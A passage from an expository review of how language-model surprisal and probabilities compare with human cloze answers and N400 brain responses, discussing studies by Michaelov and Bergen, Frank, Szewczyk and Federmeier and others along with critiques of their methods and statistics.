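loss = α × (divergence from people's answers) + (1 − α) × (surprisal of the actual next word)

The paper prints a minus sign between the two terms, which must be a mistake, since it would reward the model for assigning low probability to the real text. The model learns only from the text when α is 0 and only from people's answers when α is 1. Eisape and colleagues tried 21 values of α. For each value, they trained on 54 passages and tested on the remaining one, repeating this until they had tested on every passage.

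The divergence on unseen passages fell from 3.8 at α = 0 to 3.6 at α = .65. Predictions of reading times also improved, especially at higher values of α. The retraining used only 2,685 examples, against roughly 100 million in the LSTM's original training. But GPT-2, which had never trained on people's answers, still matched them much more closely than the retrained LSTM did, so better general language modelling helped more than this small amount of human data. Eisape and colleagues suggested using cloze answers in the original training of larger models, which would require much larger norms.

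Another approach is to ask a chat model to imitate people. In *Can LLMs capture stable human-generated sentence entropy measures?*, Pivel-Villanueva, Sterner and Knolle (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-4o to simulate how 100 people of different backgrounds would complete a sentence, then compared the entropy of its answers with that of the Peelle norms and a German set. To get a reliable human figure, they had first measured how many human answers a sentence needs before its entropy settles, meaning that each new answer changes the average by less than 0.005 bits. For 90% of sentences, 81 answers were enough in English and 111 in German, and highly predictable sentences needed as few as 20. Because these small changes can accumulate, another hundred answers could still add a few tenths of a bit.

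GPT-4o came closer to human entropies than GPT-2 XL, RoBERTa or a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, but the result depended on the prompt and on how the researchers extracted answers. Reading probabilities directly gave the smallest errors, while repeatedly sampling answers better reproduced the variation in people's entropies. Pivel-Villanueva and colleagues conclude that models cannot simply replace human norms. Matching entropy is also an easier test than matching words. If 82 of 100 people end "She likes her tea with milk and" with "sugar", 12 with "honey" and 6 with "stevia", the entropy is about 0.85 bits. A model that swapped the figures for "sugar" and "stevia" would have the same entropy.

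## Eleven N400 experiments run through two recurrent networks

Researchers have compared models with readers' N400s as well as with their written completions. Some correlate surprisal with the N400 over ordinary text, while others run the sentences from published N400 experiments through a network.

### Surprisal and the N400 in ordinary text

Frank, Otten and colleagues (2015), in *The ERP response to the amount of information conveyed by words*, recorded EEG from 24 people as they read 205 sentences from three little-known novels, one word at a time. They chose ordinary sentences, with no errors, absurdities or experimental manipulations, so that the results would apply to reading in general.

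They trained three kinds of model on British texts and used them to estimate surprisal. The n-gram models counted sequences of two to four words. The recurrent networks processed one word at a time and kept a running summary. The phrase-structure grammars computed each word's probability from the possible grammatical structures of the sentence.

Frank and colleagues also calculated entropy reduction, which is how much a word reduces the uncertainty about the rest of the sentence. They calculated both surprisal and entropy reduction for parts of speech as well as for words, and compared all four measures with six components of the brain response. Because so many comparisons would produce some matches by chance, they looked for candidates in the data from half of the readers and tested those on the other half. Of the four candidates they found, only the link between word surprisal and the N400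 held up.

A one-standard-deviation increase in a word's surprisal was associated with an N400 that was 0.17 to 0.22 microvolts larger, after controlling for the word's length, frequency and position. The better a model predicted the text, the more closely its surprisal fitted the N400. Frank and colleagues argue that a hidden third factor is therefore unlikely to explain the correlation, since it would also have to explain why the better models fit better. The grammars' surprisal explained nothing about the N400 beyond what the simple n-gram models explained.

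A correlation like this does not show what makes the surprising words surprising. Part of the correlation came from the contrast between content words and function words such as "the" and "of", which tend to have lower surprisal and smaller N400s. There was no reliable effect among function words alone. The novels also contain no ungrammatical sentences or reversed roles, so a model could exaggerate the importance of such errors and still fit the N400 well. Only a test on sentences with errors would reveal the problem.

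### The sentences and the networks

Michaelov and Bergen (2020) asked which experimental manipulations affect surprisal and the N400 in the same way. They ran the sentences from eleven published experiments through two networks and tested whether surprisal differed between conditions. They checked whether surprisal also differed significantly, and in the same direction, wherever the N400 did.

The eleven experiments come from six papers. Urbach and Kutas ran three on typical and atypical objects, with and without "few" and "rarely". Kim and Osterhout ran two on sentences like "The hearty meal was devouring the kids". Kutas (1993) ran one on endings related to the expected word. Two more on related words come from Ito, Corley and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting form and meaning*. Osterhout and Mobley (1995) supplied two sets of sentences, one with mismatched pronouns and one with senseless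 verbs. The last experiment, on missing prepositions and unsuitable nouns, is from Ainsworth-Darnell, Shulman and Boland (1998), in *Dissociating Brain Responses to Syntactic and Semantic Anomalies*.

Both networks were LSTMs, the kind of recurrent network that Eisape and colleagues later retrained on cloze answers. The smaller had a vocabulary of 50,000 words and was trained on 90 million tokens, and the larger had a vocabulary of nearly 800,000 words and was trained on 1 billion. Transformers such as GPT-2 already existed, but Michaelov and Bergen considered LSTMs more plausible models of a human reader because an LSTM takes in a sentence word by word and a word's influence fades with distance. They also wanted to set a baseline. In their view, anyone who proposes that the N400 reflects more than exposure to language should have to show that the additional factor improves on these results.

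The table gives the main comparisons. The descriptions of the N400 are Michaelov and Bergen's summaries of the original papers.

| Manipulation | Example | N400 in people | Surprisal in the networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical or atypical object | "Prosecutors accuse defendants / sheriffs" | Smaller for "defendants" | Lower for "defendants" |
| Typical object after "few" or "most" | "Few / most prosecutors accuse defendants" | Larger after "few" | No significant difference |
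| Expected ending, or a plausible alternative that is related or unrelated to it | "The pizza was too hot to eat / chew"; "The paint turned out to be the wrong color / consistency" | Smallest for the expected ending, then related, then unrelated | Larger network: same order. Smaller network: related and unrelated alike |
| Expected word, or a senseless one that is related, similar in form or unrelated | "… to the library to borrow a book / page / hook / sofa" | Smallest for "book", then "page"; "hook" and "sofa" alike | Same order |
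| Sensible or senseless verb | "The boat sailed down the river and sank / coughed" | Smaller for "sank" | Lower for "sank" |
| Matching or mismatched pronoun | "The aunt heard that she / he had won the lottery" | No difference at the pronoun | Higher for "he" |
| Unsuitable noun, with or without "to" | "The chef entrusted the recipe to carrots / carrots" | No difference | Higher without "to" |
| Verb form that reverses the roles | "The murder had been witnessed / witnessing" | No difference | Higher for "witnessing" |
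| The same wrong form after a related or unrelated subject | "The murder had been witnessing"; "The unpleasant cough syrup was witnessing" | Smaller after "murder" | Lower after "murder" |

### Related words

The networks reproduced all the broad contrasts between words that fit and words that don't. Distinguishing related from unrelated wrong endings is a harder test, because both are very unlikely answers in a cloze test.

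Ito and colleagues wrote 160 sentence beginnings, each of which led most people to expect a particular word, with an average cloze probability of 80%. Each had four possible continuations. In the library example, "book" was the expected word and the other three were implausible. "Page" is related to "book" in meaning, "hook" resembles it in spelling and sound, and "sofa" is unrelated. In the first experiment, 24 students read the sentences at half a second per word. Words like "page" evoked a smaller N400 than the unrelated words, but words like "hook" did not.

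As with "palms" and "pines", "page" may produce a smaller N400 than "sofa" because readers already expect "book". Or "page" may be a slightly more sensible ending, and volunteers did rate the related words as a little less implausible. To test this, Ito and colleagues divided the sentences into two groups, matched for plausibility, according to how strongly people expected one word. In the more predictable group, the N400 was 2.3 microvolts smaller for related words than for unrelated ones. In the other group, the difference was 0.75 microvolts and not reliable. If plausibility were the cause, the difference should have been about the same in both groups.

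Both networks put the four words in the same order as the N400 did. "Hook" and "sofa" did not differ significantly in either network (p = .080 in the smaller and .399 in the larger). Michaelov and Bergen count this as a match for both of Ito's experiments. In the second experiment, however, another 24 students read the same sentences at 700 milliseconds per word. In the more predictable half of the sentences, words like "hook" now had an N400 2.6 microvolts smaller than the unrelated words, about the same reduction as for words like "page". Readers seem to activate the form of an expected word too, if they have enough time and a strong enough expectation. Surprisal doesn't depend on reading speed, so a network gives each word the same value in both experiments and cannot match a difference between them.

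The eleven experiments provide fewer than eleven independent tests of the networks. Ito's two experiments used the same sentences, so they amount to a single test, and Urbach and Kutas's three experiments share much of their material.

Unlike Ito's endings, Kutas's make sense. "Chew" and "consistency" are reasonable endings for their sentences, though few people would give either. According to Ito and colleagues, the related endings evoked a smaller N400 than the unrelated ones at every speed Kutas tried, from a tenth of a second per word to more than a second. The larger network also gave the related endings lower surprisal. The smaller network did not distinguish them (p = .820), although it had separated "page" from "sofa". The two networks differ in size, vocabulary and training text, so it is unclear which of these caused the difference. Still, the contrast suggests that some failures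 are specific to one network, and that a better model trained only on text might not share them.

### Failures in two directions

Neither network's surprisal at typical words such as "defendants" changed significantly after "few" or "rarely", so here surprisal did not reflect a distinction that appears in the N400. Michaelov and Bergen suggest that the N400 may depend on a more explicit representation of quantity than surprisal can capture.

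In the other failures, surprisal rises where the N400 does not. "The aunt heard that he had won the lottery" is acceptable if "he" refers to someone else, and the N400 to the pronoun was the same for "he" and "she". Both networks assigned higher surprisal to "he". This is sensible as a prediction about text, since a sentence that has just mentioned an aunt is more likely to continue with "she".

Osterhout and Mobley also measured the N400 at the last word of these sentences. It was larger after a mismatched pronoun, but only in readers who took the mismatch for a grammatical error. The networks showed no difference there. Michaelov and Bergen do not count this for or against the networks, because they might resemble the readers who accepted the sentence.

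The networks partly reproduced the N400 results for Kim and Osterhout's sentences. Like the N400, surprisal at "witnessing" was lower after "the murder had been" than after an unrelated subject such as cough syrup. But both networks also gave "witnessing" higher surprisal than the correct form, "witnessed" (p < .001), a difference that the N400 does not reliably show. Lee and colleagues found the same exaggerated difference in seven transformers four years later.

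The sentences about the chef combine two errors. "Entrusted" needs "to" before the person who receives something, and a carrot cannot be entrusted with a recipe. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability, so if each error divides that probability, the increases in surprisal add. Suppose that leaving out "to" makes any noun 100 times less likely, and that "carrots" is 1,000 times less likely than "relatives" with or without "to". The first error adds 6.6 bits of surprisal and the second 10 bits, so "The chef entrusted the recipe carrots" has 16.6 bits more than the correct sentence. If the N400 is large by default and shrinks only when the context supports a word, a second error cannot enlarge it once the context gives "carrots" no support. This fits the human result, in which the double error evoked no larger an N400 than "to carrots" did.

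The human response to the missing "to" alone is less clear. According to Michaelov and Bergen, "The chef entrusted the recipe relatives" also evoked a larger N400 than the correct sentence, and this N400 did not differ significantly from the one to "to carrots". The networks showed the same pattern and so appear to succeed, but that pattern is hard to reconcile with the abstract of the original paper, where Ainsworth-Darnell and colleagues report that syntactic anomalies evoked a P600, semantic anomalies an N400, and double anomalies both.

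A working paper with the same design agrees with the abstract. Darnell, in *Discriminating Between Syntactic and Semantic Processing*, had 32 students read sentences such as "Lee introduced his dog to everyone at the big party", along with versions that lacked "to", replaced "everyone" with "entrances", or did both. The unsuitable noun and the double error each produced a reliably larger N400 than the correct sentence. The missing "to" produced a P600 but no reliable increase in the N400. If that is right, the networks exaggerated the effect of this grammatical error as well, and their apparent success was a failure.

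Darnell also considers whether the responses differ because readers can easily restore a missing "to", whereas "entrances" could have replaced a reference to any of many people. A word's surprisal does not depend on how easily a reader could repair the sentence, so an easily corrected slip can have the same surprisal as complete nonsense.

### Significant differences and the sizes of effects

Michaelov and Bergen compare which differences are significant, and significance depends on both noise and effect size. EEG recordings vary a great deal from trial to trial and reader to reader, while a network gives the same surprisal every time it processes a sentence. A small difference can therefore be significant in the networks but not in people. Some differences that are significant only in the networks may match real but faint effects in people, such as the near-significant N400 difference between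 "devouring" and "devoured".

The .05 cutoff can also count a nearly significant difference as no difference. The larger network's surprisals for "The chef entrusted the recipe relatives" and "to carrots" differed with p = .056, which counts as no difference and so agrees with the N400 result as Michaelov and Bergen describe it. With slightly more sentences, the same network might have failed to match that result. Their charts show which condition was higher in each comparison but have no scale, so a reader cannot tell whether surprisal differed by one bit or ten.

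Converting bits into microvolts would also be difficult, because an effect's size in one kind of experiment does not tell us how large it should be in another. If each standard deviation of surprisal in ordinary text adds about 0.2 microvolts to the N400, the 2.3-microvolt difference between "sofa" and "page" would require a surprisal gap of more than ten standard deviations. Frank and colleagues noticed a similar mismatch. Their N400s differed by about 1 microvolt over the whole range of surprisal, while experiments with specially written sentences often find a difference of about 4 microvolts between likely and unlikely final words. They suggest that effects may be stronger at the end of a sentence, or that written stimuli contain more extreme differences in predictability.

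These problems make the individual verdicts uncertain, but the overall pattern remains. Noise in the EEG could hide a small human response to "witnessing" after "murder". It is much less likely to explain why that response was clearly smaller than after "cough syrup", while the surprisal of "witnessing" was clearly higher than that of "witnessed".

### Adding spreading activation

To explain the overreactions, Michaelov and Bergen propose that the N400 also reflects spreading activation, in which a word in the sentence partly activates words with related meanings, regardless of grammar. "Murder" would activate "witness" in all its forms, so "witnessing" would be easy to process even where it is ungrammatical.

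They sketch a way to add this to a network. The method adds up the vectors of all the words so far, ignoring their order, to get a single vector for the context. It then weights the network's probability for each possible next word by that word's similarity to the context vector before calculating surprisal. Frank and Willems had already used a similar measure, the distance between a word's vector and the sum of the vectors before it, to predict activity in brain areas linked to the N400.

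This sketch probably would not solve the problem it was meant for. Multiplying a probability by a weight adds a constant to its surprisal. "Witnessed" and "witnessing" have nearly the same meaning, so they should be about equally similar to "the murder had been" and get about the same weight. The gap between their surprisals would then barely change. The weighting would mainly widen the gap between "murder" and "cough syrup", which the networks already had in the right direction.

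Adding activation to the probabilities would work better. Suppose a network gives "witnessed" a probability of .05 and "witnessing" .00005, a gap of 10 bits. If relatedness added .02 to each, the values would be .07 and .02005, a gap of only 1.8 bits. The same change would do little for "he" and "she", since mentioning an aunt doesn't obviously activate one pronoun more than the other. It also wouldn't help with "few", which hardly changes the sum of the vectors. Michaelov and Bergen say that quantifiers seem to need a more detailed representation of meaning and the attraction sentences a shallower one.

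They conclude that exposure to language alone cannot fully account for the N400, and that quantifiers, event structure and grammatical errors require some other way of learning. That is a strong conclusion to draw from two LSTMs, one of which succeeded with Kutas's sentences where the other failed. The results do show that low probability and a large N400 don't always occur together, even when the network's probabilities track the N400 in most other ways.

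### Related words in eight transformers

In the 2020 study, the networks favoured words like "page" over words like "sofa" without any added activation. In *Collateral facilitation in humans and language models*, Michaelov and Bergen (2022) tested whether transformers do the same and considered what that implies about readers.

Psychologists disagree about why a senseless word benefits from being related to a sensible one. Katherine DeLong and Marta Kutas explain this as a side effect of prediction, in which "page" is "collaterally facilitated" when readers prepare for "book". Others think an efficient predictive system would not waste effort on words that make no sense, and propose a separate mechanism that links associated words. A language model learns only to predict words, so if it also favours "page", a predictive system can produce the effect.

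The transformers read sentences from three experiments. The first was Ito's. The second, by DeLong and colleagues (2019), used sentences like "The commuter drove to work in her car / brakes / poetry", with an expected, a related and an unrelated ending. In the third, by Metusalem and colleagues (2012), the related word fitted the event in the text but had no particular link to the expected word. After a story about a mountain biker who runs into a tree, "It's a good thing he was wearing his" could end with "helmet", "dirt" or "table". The art-museum sentence with "painting" and "toothbrush" comes from the same set. In all three experiments, the related and unrelated words had a cloze probability of zero, and the related words evoked a smaller N400 than the unrelated words.

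The table gives the F statistic for the difference in surprisal between related and unrelated words. A larger F means a clearer difference relative to the variation between items.

| Model | Type | Ito and colleagues | DeLong and colleagues | Metusalem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Masked | 7.2 | under 0.1 | 77.1 |
| ALBERT | Masked | 20.6 | 6.3 | 78.7 |
| XLM-R | Masked, multilingual | 21.2 | 18.2 | 83.4 |
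| RoBERTa | Masked | 60.8 | 50.7 | 188.1 |
| GPT-2 | Autoregressive | 64.0 | 120.7 | 211.5 |
| GPT-Neo | Autoregressive | 64.1 | 111.7 | 200.1 |
| GPT-J | Autoregressive | 62.5 | 132.6 | 265.5 |
| XGLM | Autoregressive, multilingual | 72.6 | 122.4 | 222.5 |

The related words had significantly lower surprisal in 23 of the 24 tests. The exception was BERT on DeLong's sentences (p = .93). Michaelov and Bergen point out that BERT was the least powerful of the models and take this as a sign that better language models make more human-like predictions. They see no difference between masked and autoregressive models.

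The F statistics suggest otherwise, since every masked model has a lower value than every autoregressive one on each set of sentences. The procedure may be responsible. Michaelov and Bergen cut off every sentence just before the critical word, which suits autoregressive models but not masked ones. BERT almost completely failed the commonsense set when Lialin and colleagues left out the full stop after the blank. BERT's exceptional result on DeLong's sentences may therefore come from unfamiliar input rather than lower sensitivity to which words are related.

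Michaelov and Bergen argue that a separate associative mechanism is unnecessary, at least for explaining this effect, because a system that only predicts already produces it. One mechanism would also account for both words related to the expected ending and words related to the event. They acknowledge that a computer model cannot prove how the brain produces the effect.

The phrase "prediction alone" describes what the models were trained to do but gives little information about how they do it. A network might learn to raise the probability of any word associated with the recent context because this usually improves its predictions, and that would be an associative mechanism inside a predictive system. We would expect such a network to prefer "medication" over "guest" as the discoverer of a cure, as the models did, and to be affected by a single related word, as BERT was. The results therefore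 weaken the case for a second mechanism in the brain, but they do not show that people or models manage without association.

The argument also covers only the three sets of sentences. The 2022 study did not include "The murder had been witnessing", for which the 2020 study had invoked spreading activation. Transformers also show a surprisal effect there that the N400 lacks. To test the idea further, Michaelov and Bergen suggest writing sentences in which a language model gives the related and unrelated words equal probability, then recording the N400 to both. If the related words still evoked a smaller N400, the model's predictions would not be enough to explain it.

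## Whether surprisal predicts the N400 better than human guesses do

The comparison of eleven experiments showed that surprisal and the N400 often rise and fall in the same conditions. It did not show how closely surprisal follows the size of the N400, or whether it does so better than cloze probability, the measure N400 researchers had relied on since the 1980s. *So Cloze yet So Far* (Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen, 2021) compared how well surprisal and cloze probability predict the N400 in recordings of individual readers.

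### A test meant to favour cloze

The recordings come from an experiment that Nieuwland and colleagues ran in nine laboratories in the United Kingdom. The 334 participants read sentences one word at a time, and each sentence contained a target noun that was either the most expected word or an unlikely one. The researchers measured the N400 as the average voltage at six electrodes over the crown and back of the head, between 200 and 500 milliseconds after the noun appeared. To get cloze probabilities, they cut each sentence off just before the noun and had 30 people continue it.

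In an earlier study, surprisal had predicted the N400 better than cloze, but some of the endings had matched cloze probabilities and others had a cloze of zero, so cloze had little chance of predicting differences between them. Michaelov and colleagues wanted to favour cloze as much as possible, so they chose an experiment designed to vary cloze probability. They removed every noun that nobody had supplied in the cloze test, because cloze gives all such nouns a probability of zero, while a language model can give them different probabilities. They also removed nouns missing from any model's vocabulary. This left 15,551 of 25,849 trials (one reader's response to one noun), on 94 sentences. With the zeros gone, they could also convert cloze probabilities to surprisal, and they tested both versions.

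The comparison covered eight models: the two recurrent networks from the study of eleven experiments, three autoregressive transformers (Transformer-XL, the largest GPT-2 and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3) and three masked models (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT). Each model received only the part of the sentence before the noun, which matches what the readers had seen but puts masked models at a disadvantage. The nouns had an average cloze probability of .63. GPT-3 assigned them an average probability of .53, RoBERTa .50 and the smaller recurrent network .09.

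### Comparing the regressions

For each measure of predictability, Michaelov and colleagues fitted a linear mixed-effects regression that predicted the N400 on every trial from that measure and the laboratory. The regression gave each reader and each sentence its own baseline, because some people produce larger N400s than others whatever they read, and some sentences evoke larger ones.

They ranked the regressions by Akaike's information criterion (AIC):

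AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of quantities the regression estimates, and L is the likelihood, or how probable the recorded data are under the fitted regression. A lower AIC is better. The first term penalizes regressions with a larger k, but these all had the same k, so their AICs differ only because of the likelihood. By a common rule of thumb, two regressions whose AICs differ by less than 2 have similar support, and a difference of 4 or more is considerable.

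The regression with cloze surprisal had an AIC of 113,227.2, and the one with GPT-3 surprisal had an AIC of 113,215.8. The difference of 11.4 gives an evidence ratio of e^(11.4/2), or about 300, so the GPT-3 regression is about 300 times likelier to be the better description of the data. This ratio measures the strength of the evidence for GPT-3, not how much better it predicts. Compared with a regression that ignores predictability, cloze surprisal lowers the AIC by about 27 and GPT-3 surprisal by about 39, so thirty people's guesses achieve about 70% of GPT-3's improvement. The AICs for cloze surprisal and raw cloze probability differed by only 1.5, too little to choose between them, and Michaelov and colleagues used cloze surprisal for the remaining comparisons.

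They then tested whether each model's surprisal improved a regression that already contained cloze surprisal, and whether cloze surprisal improved a regression that already contained the model's surprisal. The table gives p-values corrected for the number of tests. The AIC gaps for the last four models are derived from the paper's test statistics.

| Model | AIC relative to cloze surprisal | Does the model add to cloze? | Does cloze add to the model? |
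|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | −11.4 | Yes (p = .004) | No (p = 1) |
| RoBERTa | −8.4 | Yes (p = .005) | No (p = .38) |
| ALBERT | −6.5 | Yes (p = .026) | No (p = .82) |
| BERT | −1.4 | Yes (p = .015) | Yes (p = .027) |
| GPT-2 | +3.1 | No (p = .14) | Yes (p = .028) |
| Transformer-XL | +10.2 | No (p = .42) | Yes (p = .002) |
| Larger recurrent network | +12.1 | No (p = .26) | Yes (p = .001) |
| Smaller recurrent network | +23.0 | No (p = 1) | Yes (p < .001) |

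Surprisal from GPT-3, RoBERTa and ALBERT fitted the N400 better than cloze did, and adding cloze did not reliably improve the fit for any of the three. BERT and cloze each explained something the other did not. The remaining four models fitted worse than cloze, though GPT-2 was only slightly worse. Michaelov and colleagues write that every gap in fit except BERT's exceeds 4, but GPT-2's is about 3 by their own statistics.

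Earlier studies had found that cloze predicted reading times better than language models did. Michaelov and colleagues point out that none of those studies used a model stronger than the larger recurrent network, which also did worse than cloze in their own study. They recommend that researchers who need to control word predictability use surprisal from a strong model alongside cloze, or even in its place.

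### Ninety-four sentences and thirty guesses

The number of trials makes the evidence look larger than it is. A model assigns each sentence's noun one surprisal value, which is the same for every reader, so the 15,551 trials contain only 94 different values per model. With about 165 readers per sentence, the average N400 for each sentence is quite precise. But the AIC doesn't show whether the ranking would be the same on another 94 sentences, and a few unusual items could move a model up or down. The sentences are also mostly of one kind, in which the context points strongly to a single word.

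Thirty guesses also give only a rough estimate of a word's probability. If the true probability is .5, the cloze probability will fall between about .32 and .68 in 95% of samples of that size. If the true probability is .02, there is a 55% chance that nobody will write the word. Michaelov and colleagues removed zero-cloze words to help cloze, but this removes many of these unlikely words and keeps the ones that somebody happened to write, whose cloze probability is at least .033 and therefore too high.

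In the comparison with reading times, GPT-2 lost its lead over cloze when Nair and Oh restricted it to as many draws as there were human answers. Some of GPT-3's lead here may likewise come from having an exact probability instead of thirty answers. An exact probability is a good practical reason to use GPT-3, but it does not show that GPT-3's expectations are closer to readers' than the answers of several thousand people would be. Human guesses could also be scored differently. In *When Meaning Matters Most*, Arkhipova, Lopopolo and colleagues object that cloze credits only the exact word although the N400 responds mainly to meaning, and they propose measuring how predictable a word's semantic features are.

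Which measure predicts the N400 better also depends on the words. In *Context-based facilitation of semantic access follows both logarithmic and linear functions*, Szewczyk and Federmeier (2021) reanalysed an experiment in which 32 students read sentences with expected or unexpected endings. At least 18 people had completed each sentence, even fewer than in the nine-laboratory study. Among endings that at least 5% of people had given, cloze predicted the N400 better than the largest GPT-2 did. Adding cloze to a regression with GPT-2's probabilities improved the fit significantly (p = .000001), but adding GPT-2's probabilities to a regression with cloze did not (p = .79).

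Almost all the other endings had a cloze probability of zero, so cloze could not predict the differences in the N400 among them. GPT-2's surprisal predicted differences of more than 4 microvolts, a wider range than the 2.5 microvolts among the expected words. Human guesses therefore did better than GPT-2 except on words that people don't produce. They also did better on the nine-laboratory data, which included no zero-cloze words.

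### Expectancy, plausibility and relatedness

In *Strong Prediction*, Michaelov and colleagues used the experiment with "It's hard to admit when one is wrong / incorrect / lonely / screened" to test whether three effects on the N400 are really a single effect. Expected endings evoke a smaller N400 than unexpected ones, plausible endings a smaller one than implausible ones, and endings related to the expected word a smaller one than equally unlikely unrelated endings.

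Preactivation could also come from similarity between words rather than prediction. On this account, each word in a sentence leaves its features of meaning active for a short time, so a later word that shares them takes less work to process. Other researchers think that both processes operate. Earlier experiments had already made similarity alone an unlikely explanation. In one, a sentence about a tin can in a garbage disposal ended senselessly in "aluminum". The relation to "tin" made the N400 a little smaller, but whether the sentence made sense had a far greater effect.

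Michaelov and colleagues measured similarity using word vectors from GloVe and fastText, two widely used programs that base each word's vector on the words that appear near it in text. They averaged the vectors of the words before the ending and computed the cosine of the angle between this average and the ending's vector. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The other measures were GPT-3 surprisal, cloze probability and people's plausibility ratings.

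Adding any one of these measures to a regression improved its fit to the N400. The improvement, measured as χ² (twice the gain in log-likelihood), was 126.6 for GPT-3 surprisal, 114.5 for plausibility ratings, 49.1 for fastText similarity, 31.6 for cloze and 30.6 for GloVe similarity. Cloze was at a disadvantage here because three of the four kinds of ending had cloze probabilities near zero. People's plausibility ratings of the finished sentences predicted the N400 far better than their guesses at the last word, and came much closer to GPT-3.

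When Michaelov and colleagues combined the measures, cloze and similarity each improved a regression that contained the other, as the two-process view predicts. But neither kind of similarity (χ² = 0.4 for both) nor the plausibility ratings (χ² = 1.9, p = .72) improved a regression that already contained GPT-3 surprisal. The paper's figures imply that adding surprisal to a regression with the ratings would improve it, by a χ² of about 14.

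The result for relatedness was less clear. Michaelov and colleagues measured how similar each ending was to the best completion, for example "incorrect" when the best completion was "wrong". Adding this similarity to GPT-3 surprisal gave a χ² of 4.0 with GloVe and 4.3 with fastText. Both were significant at the .05 level before correction for the number of tests (p = .044 and .039), but not after. When they left out the best completions, which always have a similarity of 1, the uncorrected p-values fell to .025 and .017, but the corrected ones stayed above .05. Similarity could improve the prediction because, on average, related endings evoked nearly the same N400 as the best completions, but GPT-3 gave them clearly higher surprisal.

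### Whether the N400 is wholly predictability

Michaelov and colleagues conclude that predictability, if measured well enough, accounts for all the effects they examined. *So Cloze yet so Far* supports this with the related but senseless words in Ito's sentences, which evoke a smaller N400 than unrelated ones although nobody guesses either. Researchers had taken this as a sign that something other than prediction affects the N400, but even the recurrent networks gave the related words lower surprisal, so those words may be more predictable than the unrelated ones.

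The argument does show that words with equal cloze can differ in predictability. It is less clear whether it removes the need for a second process, because GPT-3 surprisal doesn't measure prediction alone. It correlated at .85 with human ratings of implausibility, and at −.71 and −.73 with the two measures of similarity to the best completion. A network that learns to predict text will use plausibility and relatedness wherever they help. If the brain had one process for prediction and another for association, surprisal could account for the effects of both. Michaelov and colleagues accept that their results are compatible with two processes, but prefer a single-process account because it is simpler.

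A better test would use sentences in which a word is related to its context but unlikely to appear there, and they give some examples. "Eat" evokes about the same N400 in "For breakfast the eggs would only eat" as in "For breakfast the boys would only eat". "Menu" evokes about the same N400 in "John left the restaurant. Before long, he opened the menu" as it does after "John entered the restaurant". Surprisal should be higher in the odd version of each pair. The recurrent networks had failed on similar sentences, but Michaelov and colleagues considered the question open for transformers, which fit the N400 better. They suggest that readers may activate the stem "devour" or its meaning, so that the ending "-ing" has too little effect to detect at the scalp. Lee and colleagues later found the exaggerated response in seven transformers, all far smaller than GPT-3, and *On the Limits of LLM Surprisal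 as a Functional Explanation* (2025) presents counter-evidence from German.

People's predictions also cannot come only from text. Faces, gestures, pictures and everyday sounds evoke N400s that depend on how well they fit their context, and the N400 to a word is sensitive to what people know about how the thing it names looks and feels. GPT-3 learned only from text, so its success suggests that, for written sentences, the statistics of language contain most of the relevant information, however readers acquired it.

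Michaelov and colleagues interpret the results as support for predictive coding. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts its input and uses the difference between prediction and input, the prediction error, to correct its internal model. Language models learn in a comparable way, because training minimizes the average surprisal of the words that come next. If the N400 reflects the brain's prediction error, it should vary with surprisal, as it does in these results.

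Other accounts predict this too. A word that the context has partly activated needs less further activation when it arrives, whether or not the brain computes an error or learns from it. Words that are easy to integrate into a sentence also tend to be probable, as Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge. To support predictive coding in particular, an experiment would have to show that a large N400 changes what the reader expects later.

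The ranking of models also casts doubt on the idea that a better fit reveals a shared mechanism. The recurrent networks, which Michaelov and Bergen had considered the more plausible models of a reader, came last. Two masked models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, beat GPT-2, although they are trained to predict a word from the context on both sides and readers do not see the words that come next. GPT-3 had trained on some 300 billion tokens, which would take thousands of years to read aloud. The three best models all estimate well which words fit a context, but they learned to do so in ways that people could not have.

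### The shape of the link

All these regressions assume a particular relationship between probability and the N400. If the brain activates words in proportion to their probability, as Brothers and Kuperberg propose, the N400 should shrink linearly as probability rises. If the brain instead updates a distribution over all possible words, the N400 should follow surprisal, which is logarithmic. The two accounts' predictions differ most for unlikely words. Two words with natural log probabilities of −10 and −20 differ in probability by less than .00005, so the first account predicts nearly the same N400 for both, while the second predicts a large difference.

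Szewczyk and Federmeier found evidence for both curves. Among expected endings the N400 followed probability, and among unexpected ones it followed the logarithm. They therefore fitted the whole range with a sum:

N400 amplitude = β₁ ln p + β₂ p

The analysis also controlled for properties such as word frequency. The estimated coefficients were 0.33 microvolts for the logarithmic term (β₁) and 1.43 for the linear term (β₂). Positive values mean that the N400 shrinks as probability rises. Doubling a word's probability from .0001 to .0002 shrinks the N400 by 0.23 microvolts, almost all of it from the logarithmic term. Doubling it from .5 to 1 shrinks the N400 by 0.94 microvolts, three-quarters of it from the linear term.

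They explain the linear and logarithmic terms by how words relate to features of meaning. If a word's probability is the product of the probabilities of its many features, and the brain's work is the sum of the work on each feature, then with enough features the total work comes close to the logarithm of the word's probability, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. The linear term would arise when the context singles out one word. If a sentence about a pet that barks leads the reader to "dog", features such as the tail and the fur become active too, even though they are irrelevant to the sentence. These features would soon drop out, which fits the finding that the linear effect appeared only between about 300 and 400 milliseconds, while the logarithmic one lasted until at least 500.

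Four more datasets, with 106 readers, showed the same pattern. But the linear term made only a modest contribution. When Szewczyk and Federmeier tested the regressions on unseen trials, the linear term improved predictions in the early window but made no clear difference over the whole period from 300 to 500 milliseconds.

Michaelov and Bergen tried a single curve instead, raising surprisal to different powers in their comparison of 37 models on six datasets. A power of 1 leaves surprisal unchanged, and with a smaller power each additional bit adds less to the predicted N400. The best power overall was 0.6, at which going from 1 bit to 2 adds 0.52 units and going from 10 bits to 11 adds only 0.23. The flatter curve had a clear advantage (an AIC difference of more than 4) on three datasets, while plain surprisal had one only on the nine-laboratory data. *So Cloze yet so Far* therefore tested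 surprisal on the dataset that favors it most.

The single flatter curve and the sum of two terms explained nearly the same variation, so the data can't be used to choose between them. No theory had predicted a power of 0.6. To find where the bend comes from, Michaelov and Bergen compared the models' probabilities with cloze probabilities, using words that more than 5% of people had given. Surprisal to the power 0.6 correlated most strongly with cloze in all 30 combinations of model and dataset. They suggest that the bend is in the relationship between how often a word occurs in text and how strongly people expect it, and that the N400 changes linearly with people's expectations. If so, a model's probability is an estimate of human expectations that needs correcting, even where it predicts the N400 better than thirty guesses do.

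### Evidence from 2026

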